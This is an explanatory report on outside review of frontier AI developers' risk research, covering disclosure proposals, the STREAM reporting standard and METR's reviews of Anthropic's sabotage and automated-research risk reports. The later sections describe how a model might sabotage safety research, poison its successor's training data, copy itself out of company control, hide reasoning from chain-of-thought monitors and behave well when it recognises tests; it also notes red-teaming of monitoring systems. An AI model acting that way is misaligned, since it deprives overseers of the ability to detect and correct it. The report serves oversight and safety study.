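# Outside scrutiny of AI developers' risk research and the convergence of safety practices

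## What does outside scrutiny of a developer's risk research involve?

*Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as talking a novice through making a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or sabotaging the work of a company that uses the model. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The developer usually chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model, so it is judging a product that it also wants to sell. Outside scrutiny means that people who do not work for the developer examine some or all of that judgement.

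How much outsiders can examine depends on what the developer discloses. Many developers publish test results. *Process transparency* means also disclosing how staff chose and gathered the evidence, interpreted it and used it to reach a decision. A company that can see how a competitor reaches its decisions may copy the method, and regulators may write it into a standard or a law. *Harmonisation* is when companies' safety practices become similar, whether through imitation, agreement, standards or law.

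### The documents and the people

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Most frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

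Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, summarising its tests and safeguards. In a *risk report*, which is rarer, the developer argues for how large a given risk is, considering its models and safeguards together. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and has to explain whether, and why, it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each piece of evidence supports a particular claim, and the claims together support the conclusion.

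Much of the evidence behind a developer's risk research is confidential, and developers remove some of it from documents before sharing them, a practice called *redaction*. An *external review* is an independent expert's published assessment of a developer's evidence and reasoning. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works temporarily inside the company, with access to internal systems, documents or staff.

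### From a threat to a decision

A developer worried about bioweapons makes a series of choices before deciding whether to release a model, and a reasonable person could make most of them differently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is a good guide to these choices. It has 28 criteria for what a developer should tell its readers, each with an invented example that shows where developers have to use judgement.

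Testers start from a *threat model*, an account of who might do harm, by what route and with what help from AI. One example describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly. It assumes that skilled laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people. If the real obstacle is obtaining the materials, a test of laboratory knowledge will measure the wrong thing. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, according to the framework that METR quotes.

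Outside scrutiny also covers the test itself. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but the options can give away the answer, and a model's score may correlate poorly with how well it writes out a procedure. OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a public set of questions about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open answers to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but complain that outsiders cannot follow them without good documentation.

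*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, tools or further training. It is probably the part of testing outsiders know least about, because a low score looks the same whether the model is weak or the testers gave up early. Safety training can also lower scores, since a model that refuses to answer can score as badly as one that can't answer. In an October 2024 statement still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in writing before it answers. The company thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. That may well be right, but its staff recorded the gaps in an internal report.

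Someone also has to mark the answers. Experts disagree about borderline responses, and some developers use another AI model as the marker, even though researchers have found that such markers give higher scores to answers from their own model family. The result also depends on which score is reported. In one of the STREAM examples, the model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% on its best run. A tester worried that a single dangerous answer could do great harm would care more about the best run.

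Comparing the score with a threshold mostly takes judgment, because developers tend to write thresholds in words. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical or biological weapons, and no test score corresponds directly to "significantly". Testers therefore have to decide which scores would be strong evidence that the ability is present or absent. McCaslin and colleagues want them to do this before they run the test, when they are less tempted to change the cutoff. Even then the answer can be unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

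A model over a threshold may still go on sale if the safeguards are good enough. These include filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and protection against theft of the model. The developer has to estimate how well they would hold up against people trying to get round them, and how much risk would be left. Anthropic then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits. It may also argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose, which requires it to judge products it did not build and cannot fully inspect.

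The last step is sign-off. At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board. If the comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the report. McCaslin and colleagues point to past releases in which safety teams had only hours or days to consider the results, and they ask developers to state how long the teams had and whether any notable disagreements arose.

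### A score and the reasoning behind it

In a hypothetical case, a developer has said it will add safeguards once a model can complete 40% of a set of 50 laboratory-planning tasks. Its new model completes 12, or 24%. The company publishes the score, notes that it is below the threshold, and releases the model without the extra safeguards.

Weak elicitation is a bigger worry here than ordinary sampling error. With 50 tasks, a 95% confidence interval around the 24% pass rate runs from about 14% to about 37%, which is below the threshold of 20 tasks, or 40%. But suppose the testers gave the model one attempt at each task and no tools, and that better elicitation would double its pass rate. The same model would then complete 24 tasks, or 48%, and the conclusion would reverse. Even a two-thirds increase in the pass rate would be enough to reach the threshold.

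A reader who has only the score can confirm that 24% is below the 40% threshold, but can't judge how hard the testers tried, which is the point in dispute. To judge that, the reader needs to know how many attempts the model got, which tools it had, whether anyone in the company expected a higher score, and whether the threshold existed before the test. Publishing these details need not embarrass the developer. If the testers went back, allowed ten attempts and a search tool, and saw the model complete 13 tasks, reporting that result would make the original 24% much stronger evidence.

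McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. Here the developer might write that it would treat the threshold as crossed if any realistic set-up reached 20 tasks. A critic could then propose a set-up, and someone with access to the model could run it, so the argument about effort could be tested by experiment.

Actual thresholds are seldom this clear. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry instead call for a strong argument for safety. When a threshold has no number, an outsider who cannot see the argument has very little to check.

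### Who can check what

Developers show different audiences different parts of their risk research, and they have good reasons for withholding some of it. A full account of a bioweapons test on a model could help somebody build a weapon, and details of how a company trains its models are trade secrets. METR, which has long pressed for more disclosure, conceded in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that transparency sometimes trades off against security.

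The public can read the framework, the system card and the redacted version of any risk report. Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence and whether the company has given any explanation. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction, so readers can see where material is missing, but they cannot tell whether it would change the conclusion.

Civil society groups, such as campaign organisations and research nonprofits, mostly read the same pages, but with more time and background knowledge. They can compare a system card with the previous one, or with what the developer promised in its framework. They can also grade it using the STREAM scheme, giving one point for each criterion the developer satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. McCaslin and colleagues state that the grade covers only the reporting, so a developer could earn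 full marks for an honest description of a bad test.

Vetted experts can see more than the public because they agree to keep it confidential. When Anthropic sends a risk report out for external review, it removes only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements. They can therefore judge whether the material missing from the public version matters, and tell the public without revealing it. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

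The credibility of an assurance like that depends on the expert's independence, and the expert needs the company's cooperation to gain access. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from acting as reviewers. It also excludes teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

Governments can bring in specialists with access to classified knowledge of weapons, and several have set up AI safety or security institutes that test models themselves. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such an institute the details that are too dangerous to publish and tell it, before testing begins, which results would raise their risk estimate. The institute can then attest to both. Governments are also the only audience that can pass laws forcing a company to disclose information and penalise it for making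 false statements.

### From 2020 to 2026

The case for outside checking predates the present tests. In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that AI companies had published plenty of ethics principles but that outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies followed them. The group, whose members came from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, wanted developers to make *verifiable claims*, meaning statements that could turn out false and for which people can use evidence and argument to assess how likely they are to be true.

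"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" gives four examples of people who might need to check a developer's claims or study its systems. A user wants to know whether a translation system will keep sensitive documents private. A regulator is tracing the steps that led to an accident with a self-driving car. An academic wants to study large AI systems but lacks industry's computing power. A developer wants to know whether its competitors are following best practice or cutting corners. This last example connects scrutiny with harmonisation, because a company that can verify that its rivals are being careful has less reason to become less careful itself.

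Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations, ranging from secure computer chips to rewards for people who find flaws. The one closest to later practice was a task force on third-party auditing. In such an audit, independent outsiders get privileged, secure access to private information and check the developer's claims against it. But nobody had established methods for auditing AI systems, someone would have to pay for the audits, and the auditors would need strong incentives to be truthful. The group also warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

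In 2023, the first frontier safety frameworks gave outsiders more definite promises to check. Anthropic's took effect on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and no longer commits to absolute levels of risk regardless of what competitors do.

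In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which included a promise to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised to explain how governments, civil society and the public take part in risk assessment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when METR counted twelve published frameworks.

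External review of risk reports began in 2025. The first review listed on METR's *Updates* page, dated 28 October, was of a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Embedded evaluators followed in 2026. In March, METR published the findings of a staff member who had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

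## What should developers disclose, to whom and when?

METR's 2026 pilot assessment depended on what four companies agreed to hand over. Afterwards, METR called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. Several groups of researchers and one developer had already proposed such standards. Their proposals differ mainly on how much the public should see and whether companies should report before training, at release or on fixed dates.

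In June 2025, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* According to the summary on METR's *Featured Research* page, it covers areas for transparency about risk and specific technical questions that a developer could answer. Specific questions have a practical advantage over a general promise of openness because readers can see which ones a developer has skipped.

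### Sorting information by reader

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind proposed an early scheme for who should receive which information. The US government was then starting to require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the scheme, only governments would learn how a company builds its models, including the training data, the computing power and any upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards, including test results, dangerous abilities, accidents and near misses.

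A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join. Independent experts would see about as much of this information as the participating developers, and would advise governments on what to ask for.

The scheme excludes campaign groups and ordinary readers unless they qualify as experts who can keep the material secure. Its categories also overlap. *Alignment* techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as they intend, help a company both build its product and reduce risk, so they could count either as government-only information or as information for every recipient in the scheme. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged the overlap and offered worked examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity instead of a firm definition.

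### Before and during training

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, worked out what they could tell outsiders before a large training run begins. There are eight items:

- the expected start and end dates
- the expected amount of computation
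- a description of the training data, such as whether it includes biological sequences
- the expected capability level, and whether it approaches a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- the location, ownership, energy source and size of the computing clusters
- the security measures
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

A government can check some of these items against others. Suppose a company says it will train for 100 days on 100,000 chips, each usefully performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had declared a tenth of that, the government would have good reason to ask why. It would also have good reason to ask why if the company had predicted no gain in capability, because researchers have found fairly regular relationships,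 known as *scaling laws*, between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it.

An early statement also lets outsiders compare what a company planned with what it later did. If a company says in January that outside testers will have eight weeks, and they get one week, anyone with the statement can point out the difference.

Belfield is less definite about who should receive what. A company would tell the public whether its security meets its commitments, and give its government the details, such as its level on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. For most of the commercially sensitive items, Belfield lists the costs and benefits of publication and concludes that they must be weighed, so the paper is more useful as a list of options than as a rule.

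A forecast made before training is not an argument that the training is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but a model could be stolen or misbehave inside the company before it is deployed. In August 2026 OpenAI treated training itself as a step that needed evidence. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI wanted to do smaller training runs and evaluations first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

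A safety case for training would present that kind of evidence in a written argument before the large run began. The developer might claim that smaller models trained in the same way stayed within their permissions, that its monitoring caught the exceptions, and that the large run would be similar enough for both findings to hold. The last claim is probably the weakest because larger models can behave differently, and a reader who saw the whole argument could focus on that claim.

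### At release

*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and certify that they are complying with them. Developers would also publish a system card with each new model and update it if they substantially revised the model. They could redact sensitive material. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections could apply to employees who reported the lie.

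Anthropic wanted to exempt small companies, and suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It opposed detailed testing rules, arguing that evaluation methods go out of date within months. This worry is reasonable, but Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it already published both documents and the law would have required little extra work from it. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the law would have had the benefit of preventing companies that now publish these documents voluntarily from stopping publication when their models became more dangerous.

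A developer could comply with such a law by publishing a few sentences and a score for each test. The STREAM standard is an attempt to specify what else a reader needs.

### What STREAM requires for a single test

McCaslin and colleagues give each STREAM criterion a minimum requirement and a longer list of details needed for full credit. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for facts that appear only in someone else's paper.

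Under *threat relevance*, the developer explains which danger the test bears on, gives an example question and says what the possible scores would mean. In one invented example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work and a model that passes may still not be dangerous.

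The requirements on *test construction* cover the number of questions, the form of the answers, who wrote and checked the answer key, and how closely the markers agreed. If another organisation designed the test, the developer must disclose and justify any changes to the recommended method.

For *elicitation*, the developer lists the model version, active safeguards, tools, prompts, and limits on time and computation. It also reports results under different conditions, or states that it did not try any. The 47.3% average in the earlier STREAM example comes from the standard set-up. With better *scaffolding* (the software that helps a model plan and use tools), the average rises to 52.6%. With a larger budget and the best of five attempts, it reaches 63.7%.

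STREAM also covers *human baselines*, because a reader needs something to compare 63.7% with. The developer should say how many people took the test, their qualifications, how much time they had and whether they had a reason to try hard. If they don't try, the model looks more dangerous than it is. In the example, 15 biologists with doctorates averaged 62%. They had eight hours, internet access without AI tools, and bonuses for high scores. If both invented results came from the same test, the model would score well below the experts or about level with them, depending only on how hard its testers tried.

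When a human comparison is too expensive or would break the law, the developer has to explain why and offer another reference point. Previous AI models are a convenient one, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes worrying.

Under the last group of criteria, which covers interpretation, the developer states its conclusion and how much each test contributed to it, then predicts how much performance might improve over the next three to six months. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic already say how long they expect a model just below a threshold to stay below it. In the sample answer on staff disagreements, three of eight safety team members object to a "medium risk" rating, each for a different reason. An outside panel backs the rating two to one, and the company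 keeps it but agrees to test again sooner.

The first version of STREAM covers only question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It leaves out red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and studies that measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Those studies can reflect the real danger more closely than any benchmark, so even a perfect STREAM score would not account for some of the best evidence.

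### OpenAI's o3 card against the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three models from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, then all three settled the differences. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the companies by their own standard, but they published a reason for each grade.

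The card for o3 was comparatively good. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on ProtocolQA, the set of questions about laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The table lists some of what the card included and some of what was missing.

| Area of STREAM | OpenAI's o3 card |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | No example question from any of the tests |
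| Test construction | A clear account of the changes to ProtocolQA; for a virology test, the answer format but not its likely effect on the scores |
| Elicitation | No full description of the procedure |
| Model performance | No labelled confidence intervals for the virology test |
| Human baselines | Human scores for the virology test |
| Interpretation | No concrete statement of what would have overturned the conclusion |

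The Virology Capabilities Test shows why these gaps matter. In this test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model must find the problem in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that the new model was no better at virology.

SecureBio later tested both models with the format it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct option. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, hiding a real improvement. OpenAI said which format it had used, and it could not have followed the recommended method, which SecureBio published after the o3 card came out. But a sentence warning that the test might no longer separate strong models would have helped readers question the tie.

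The other two companies left out different information. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model outscored them on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. That comparison is also flawed because the humans took the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 bioweapons questions but didn't print an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a project.

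Companies could fix many of these problems by copying one another. At least one company partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria for some test, and no company met the other seven. Every card lacked example questions, full elicitation details and concrete conditions for changing the conclusion, which are among the things a sceptical reader would most want. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed of their time, and all three models are now old, so the counts are a poor guide to 2026 cards.

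### Models at work inside the company

Developers now use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. A model that behaved badly in this role could tamper with safety research or corrupt its successor, even if no customer had ever used it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out questions for developers about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of such models. The questions also cover models sold to the public, since a model's access to the company's research matters more here than whether outsiders can buy it.

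Charnock and colleagues know that companies will not want to answer everything, so they prioritise four questions. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them? How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards apply? When the system for training new models is changed, what share of the changes does a human expert review, and how?

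The answer to the last question could be one of the more informative numbers in any of these proposals. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, outsiders would know that the company was relying far more on its models or on automated checks, even if no test score had changed. Charnock and colleagues think companies may have to give this figure to regulators privately, because it could expose gaps in oversight. In general, they want companies to publish a high-level report and give the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators.

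Outsiders would have trouble checking the answers. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because regulators can use their published statements against them. That seems optimistic, because a false statement is only a problem for the company if somebody later discovers the truth, and outsiders are least likely to discover it when the use is internal. Charnock and colleagues themselves call for stronger outside checks and cite METR's pilot as an example.

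### Results, reasoning and dissent

Most of these proposals would give outsiders more facts, but few would let them learn how staff reached a decision, and only one would let them learn whether anyone disagreed.

| Proposal | Main readers | When | Reasoning | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Governments; developers and experts for safety information | Before and after release | Little: mainly results, incidents and descriptions of safeguards | Not requested |
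| Belfield | The public or governments, depending on the item | Before training | Some: forecasts and plans for monitoring | Not requested |
| Anthropic | The public | At release | Little: a summary of tests, results and safeguards | Only through protection for whistleblowers |
| McCaslin and colleagues | The public, with a third party vouching for sensitive details | At release | Yes, including what would change the conclusion | Yes |
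| Charnock and colleagues | The public in summary; regulators and evaluators in detail | After a significant change, or every 90 days | Some: planned responses and how the company reviews its practices | Not requested |

Charnock and colleagues ask about channels through which employees can report incidents. An outsider would learn from the answer that staff can object, but not whether anyone has. A reader of a full STREAM report would learn that three of eight people had objected, and why.

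Publishing dissent might have a drawback that McCaslin and colleagues don't discuss. Employees may express their objections more cautiously if they expect them to appear in a system card, or managers may settle disputes informally to keep them off the record. Asking developers to disclose the number and substance of objections without names would reduce the first problem, though probably not the second.

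### Objections to disclosure

The most awkward objection is that disclosure could make companies less safe by discouraging them from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, accept that a developer may prefer not to examine its internal governance too closely if it must publish what it finds. They reply that reviewers can agree to keep findings confidential, which reduces the damage to the company's reputation and may make its staff more open.

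Confidential review preserves developers' incentive to look for risks, but the public doesn't see the findings. It may be better to make missing tests visible too. Under STREAM, a developer that tried only one set-up has to state that it tried no others. Readers can then see the gap, so developers have less reason to skip tests to avoid bad news. It is unclear how much this affects their decisions in practice. Charnock and colleagues mention a 2005 study which found that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit, but deciding whether to run a test that might delay a product is quite different.

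Trade secrets are a more familiar worry. Competitors could use the start date of a training run to predict when a new product will appear, and the amount of computation to help estimate its cost. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing some facts after a short delay and replacing absolute quantities with proportions or summaries. For example, a company could tell the public that 30% of its internal computing for running models goes to research, and give regulators the number of hours. Charnock and colleagues doubt that publishing even proportions is always harmless, since competitors who saw a sudden shift towards automated research might hurry to match it. In that case the figures should stay with regulators or evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

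Companies often justify keeping their training data secret by saying that the data gives them a commercial advantage. Belfield notes an allegation that greater openness could also reveal copyrighted material and supply evidence for lawsuits. Losing an advantage that a company has paid for is a real harm, and a much stronger reason for secrecy than exposure to a valid legal claim.

Competition law complicates the choice of whom to disclose to. Belfield argues that companies can give sensitive commercial information to the public or to a government without raising competition concerns, but that private exchanges between rivals may raise them. The club of developers that Kolt and colleagues proposed would involve such exchanges, although its members would share only safety information. Passing the information through a government or another third party would reduce the risk.

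Hazardous details need different treatment, because a recipe for a pathogen is still dangerous to publish after a delay. McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer could redact the pathogen's name and the procedural steps while leaving enough for a reader to see how hard the question is. If even that would reveal too much, an independent body can vouch for the details and the developer loses no credit, though the reader then has to trust that body. Kolt and colleagues wanted government recipients to have technical skill, good security, the power to act and enough independence to act impartially, and they warned that governments would need time and talent to build these capacities.

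A similar distinction applies to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can usually publish how they train a model to behave well, since that rarely exposes a specific weakness. Publishing a precise account of the monitoring system is more dangerous, because attackers or a misaligned model with access to it could use it to avoid detection. Developers can publicly describe the type of monitoring and whether anyone has tried to defeat it, and give the details to evaluators.

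### Release dates or a calendar

Tying reports to releases is convenient because developers already publish system cards, and adding a section takes less work than writing a new document. Customers also learn about the model they are about to use. But if a company can't launch until it has finished a report, everyone will press the safety team to finish it, and the quality is likely to suffer.

Safety researchers' time is a bigger constraint on disclosure than money. They are short of time in the weeks before a launch, when they may also be running the tests. Belfield points out that companies already hold most of the information and that writing it up would cost a small fraction of what they spend on a large training run.

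Disclosure tied to a model's release can also miss the period of risk. Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own research on 10 January and releases it on 1 June. A system card published with the release would come 142 days after internal use began. A report at the end of each calendar quarter would cover that use on 31 March, after 80 days. If the company never released the model, it would publish no system card. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves part of this gap open, because its processes for assessing severe risks apply to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight.

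Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on internal models whenever the models' use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, and California's law already requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Requiring a report after each significant change catches sudden changes, but the developer has to decide what counts as significant, and frequent changes could lead to the rushed reports that fixed dates were supposed to prevent.

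Charnock and colleagues discuss a refinement from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A developer would write a safety case for its internal use of AI models and update it when something undermined the argument, such as a model gaining an ability the developer had assumed it lacked. Each report would be as long as the changes required, so a quarter with few changes might need only a short confirmation that the old argument still held. Charnock and colleagues would still require developers to report new uses in sensitive work, even if the developers believed the old argument covered those uses.

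Combining the two timetables looks better than using either alone. The system card should cover a new product's safeguards and how long staff had to consider its test results, because customers need this information at launch. A quarterly report suits internal use, human review of training changes and the company's wider argument about risk, with an earlier report after a large jump in ability. Quarterly reports would still assess current models partly on evidence about the previous quarter's models. That is acceptable while models improve gradually and the safeguards have some margin. If automated research made progress much faster, 90 days between reports would be too long.

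## What have outside reviews of developers' own risk assessments found?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published reviews of five risk assessments by Anthropic. At first it mostly agreed with the company. In May 2026 it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but judged that the company had not adequately supported it. In November it found that Anthropic's latest public report understated how much the company's research was speeding up.

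### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for obligations its policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

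According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 could do this. For example, a model might hide flaws in code to help a later model, poison its successor's training data, or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was small. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

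For each major claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly and without obvious gaps, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself believed it. It called a problem critical only if the problem made METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. A reviewer using this scheme can agree with a company's claim while finding the company's reasons for it inadequate.

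Much of the evidence was public, including capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour and observations of the model in use. METR also received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, samples from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that the model did not reach the company's threshold for autonomy.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, which was probably the most useful part of the exercise. Some concerned the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Monitors can read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if a developer penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic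 looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but by publication it had interviewed only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

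Anthropic also asked METR to comment on its redactions. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its public reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted information affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable. Only two redacted items were material to METR's assessment: the estimate of effective compute and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR.

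METR's main disagreement was about the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Hiding a bad goal might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training to keep quiet about certain aims, and to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, without spelling out why. Its weakness on long tasks would then give little reassurance. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how complex a model's actions would need to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

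An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR agreed with the company overall, but it called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed assessment. The distinction matters because Anthropic later raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low".

Five days before this review came out, METR published a summary of its recommendations to OpenAI on the risk experiments for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, together with OpenAI's follow-up. OpenAI had asked for advice on experiments rather than on a finished argument. A reviewer who comments on an experiment's design may be able to improve the evidence, but one who receives a finished argument usually has to work with what the company has already gathered. The stakes are also higher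 for downloadable models, because the developer can't recall them if the experiments missed something.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic produced a second sabotage report, for a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revised version that it received on 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and promised to update its review if any further changes affected its opinion.

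METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence as generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the report. It also drew on its own tests of the model, some of them unreleased.

METR rated the sabotage risk as low, according to a machine-written news summary, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. The summary lists two of METR's concerns: that the model might recognise tests, which would weaken the alignment assessments, and that some bad behaviour might go undetected. METR had raised much the same concerns about the pilot but discounted them partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, a reason that weakens with each more capable model.

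### Sixteen employees and a 50% floor

METR reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It focused on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated progress there as an early sign of what models could do elsewhere. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, it could not automate AI research and probably could not automate research in other fields.

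Anthropic could not establish the first step through testing because its models had *saturated* most of its autonomy tests, scoring so high that the tests could no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is mostly about whether this survey could support such a strong conclusion.

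For the review, METR received the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up. Anthropic later sent an analysis of how staff used the model, results on an index of overall capability, and examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes. METR combined this with public material and its own measurements.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would choose this answer if they put the chance at 1%, but also if they put it at 45%, which would mean nearly even odds of Anthropic crossing an important threshold within three months. The result does not distinguish these cases. METR classed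 this as a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

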